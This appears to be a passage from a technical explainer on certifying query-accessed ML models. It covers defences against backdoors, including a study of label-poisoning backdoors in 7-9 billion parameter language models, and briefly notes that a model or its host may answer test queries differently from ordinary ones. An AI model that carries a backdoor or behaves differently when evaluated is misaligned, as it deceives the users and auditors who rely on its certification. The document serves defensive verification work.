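- The user could add random noise to each input before running the model. This helps only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it.

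A later paper offers a way to remove some backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their methods need only black-box access, but they assume something about the correct answers, for instance that they are close to a linear function. If a function h is linear and h(0) = 0, then

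h(x) = h(x + u) − h(u)

for any u. In simplified form, the user never queries the suspicious input x. They draw a random u, query the model at x + u and at u, and subtract. They repeat this many times and combine the results. Because the actual method makes each queried input look like an ordinary one, a backdoor that affects few ordinary inputs will rarely affect these queries.

Adding noise to x is a weaker defence because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers at every input near x without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. An analyst who has a clean reference model would catch that attack, since nearly all queries near x would be violations. Without a clean reference, the method of Goldwasser and colleagues is more useful, provided its assumption holds. But it replaces the model's answers with cleaner ones, so it does not certify that the original model agrees with any reference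 model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison the training labels has less power. The attacker must teach the model to recognise triggers from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure to get a model that recognises them too. If the rule for recognising triggers is too hard to learn, the attacker's training also fails. In experiments with language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

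This reply does not help an analyst who has only queries. The defender in Kaneko's setting has the weights and examples of the trigger, and the result is about reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not detecting one. It also does not affect the 2022 constructions, because they do not work through the labels.

### Models that change or answer inconsistently

A model, or the company that hosts it, may handle test queries differently from ordinary ones, although mixing the test queries into normal traffic makes this harder.

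Models can also be inconsistent without anyone intending it. For example, when Li and colleagues tested a small network compiled with TensorRT, changing the batch size changed 4 of 25,088 labels. For a larger network, it changed 1 of 25,600. With TorchInductor, it changed none.

Four changes in 25,088 is a rate of about 0.016%. If that rate applied throughout a region, a certified limit of 0.1% for batches of 256 would become a limit of about 0.116% for single inputs. That difference hardly matters, but with a limit of 0.01%, the copy could pass at one batch size and fail at another. Developers should run the test at the batch size they will deploy with.

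Changing the graphics processor barely changed the certified radii. However, those radii mostly reflect the original network's sensitivity to noise, so this result does not show that the network and a compiled copy disagree equally often on both processors.

Baluta and colleagues also tested a randomised model, which adds noise inside the network and calculates its own safe radius for each image. PROVERO certified that few perturbed images changed label even at five times that radius. Certification took about 25 minutes per image, partly because each answer required 25 runs of the noisy layer.

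If a model's output can vary between runs on the same input, a violating fraction of 1% can mean that 1% of inputs always fail or that every input fails on 1% of runs. The difference matters if someone can resubmit an input. In the second case, a person who submits the same input 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one violation. An analyst can distinguish the two cases by repeating some of the queries.

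The search can return different half-widths from run to run, even when both models are stable. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge this for Ecertify and suggest averaging several runs or using a larger query budget. However, an average is not a certificate. If three runs return 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.6, but the first two runs may already have found violations in a cube of that size. The smallest value, 0.4, is safer.

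If a vendor updates its model, the old certificate no longer applies. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a customer can check for updates by resending saved queries from time to time. Any changed answer reveals an update, but unchanged answers don't rule one out. If an update alters 1% of the answers in a region, 100 random saved queries from that region have a 37% chance of missing it. Secure hardware that proves which weights are running would detect a change of weights directly. After any update, the analyst has to test the region again, preferably with inputs the vendor has not seen.
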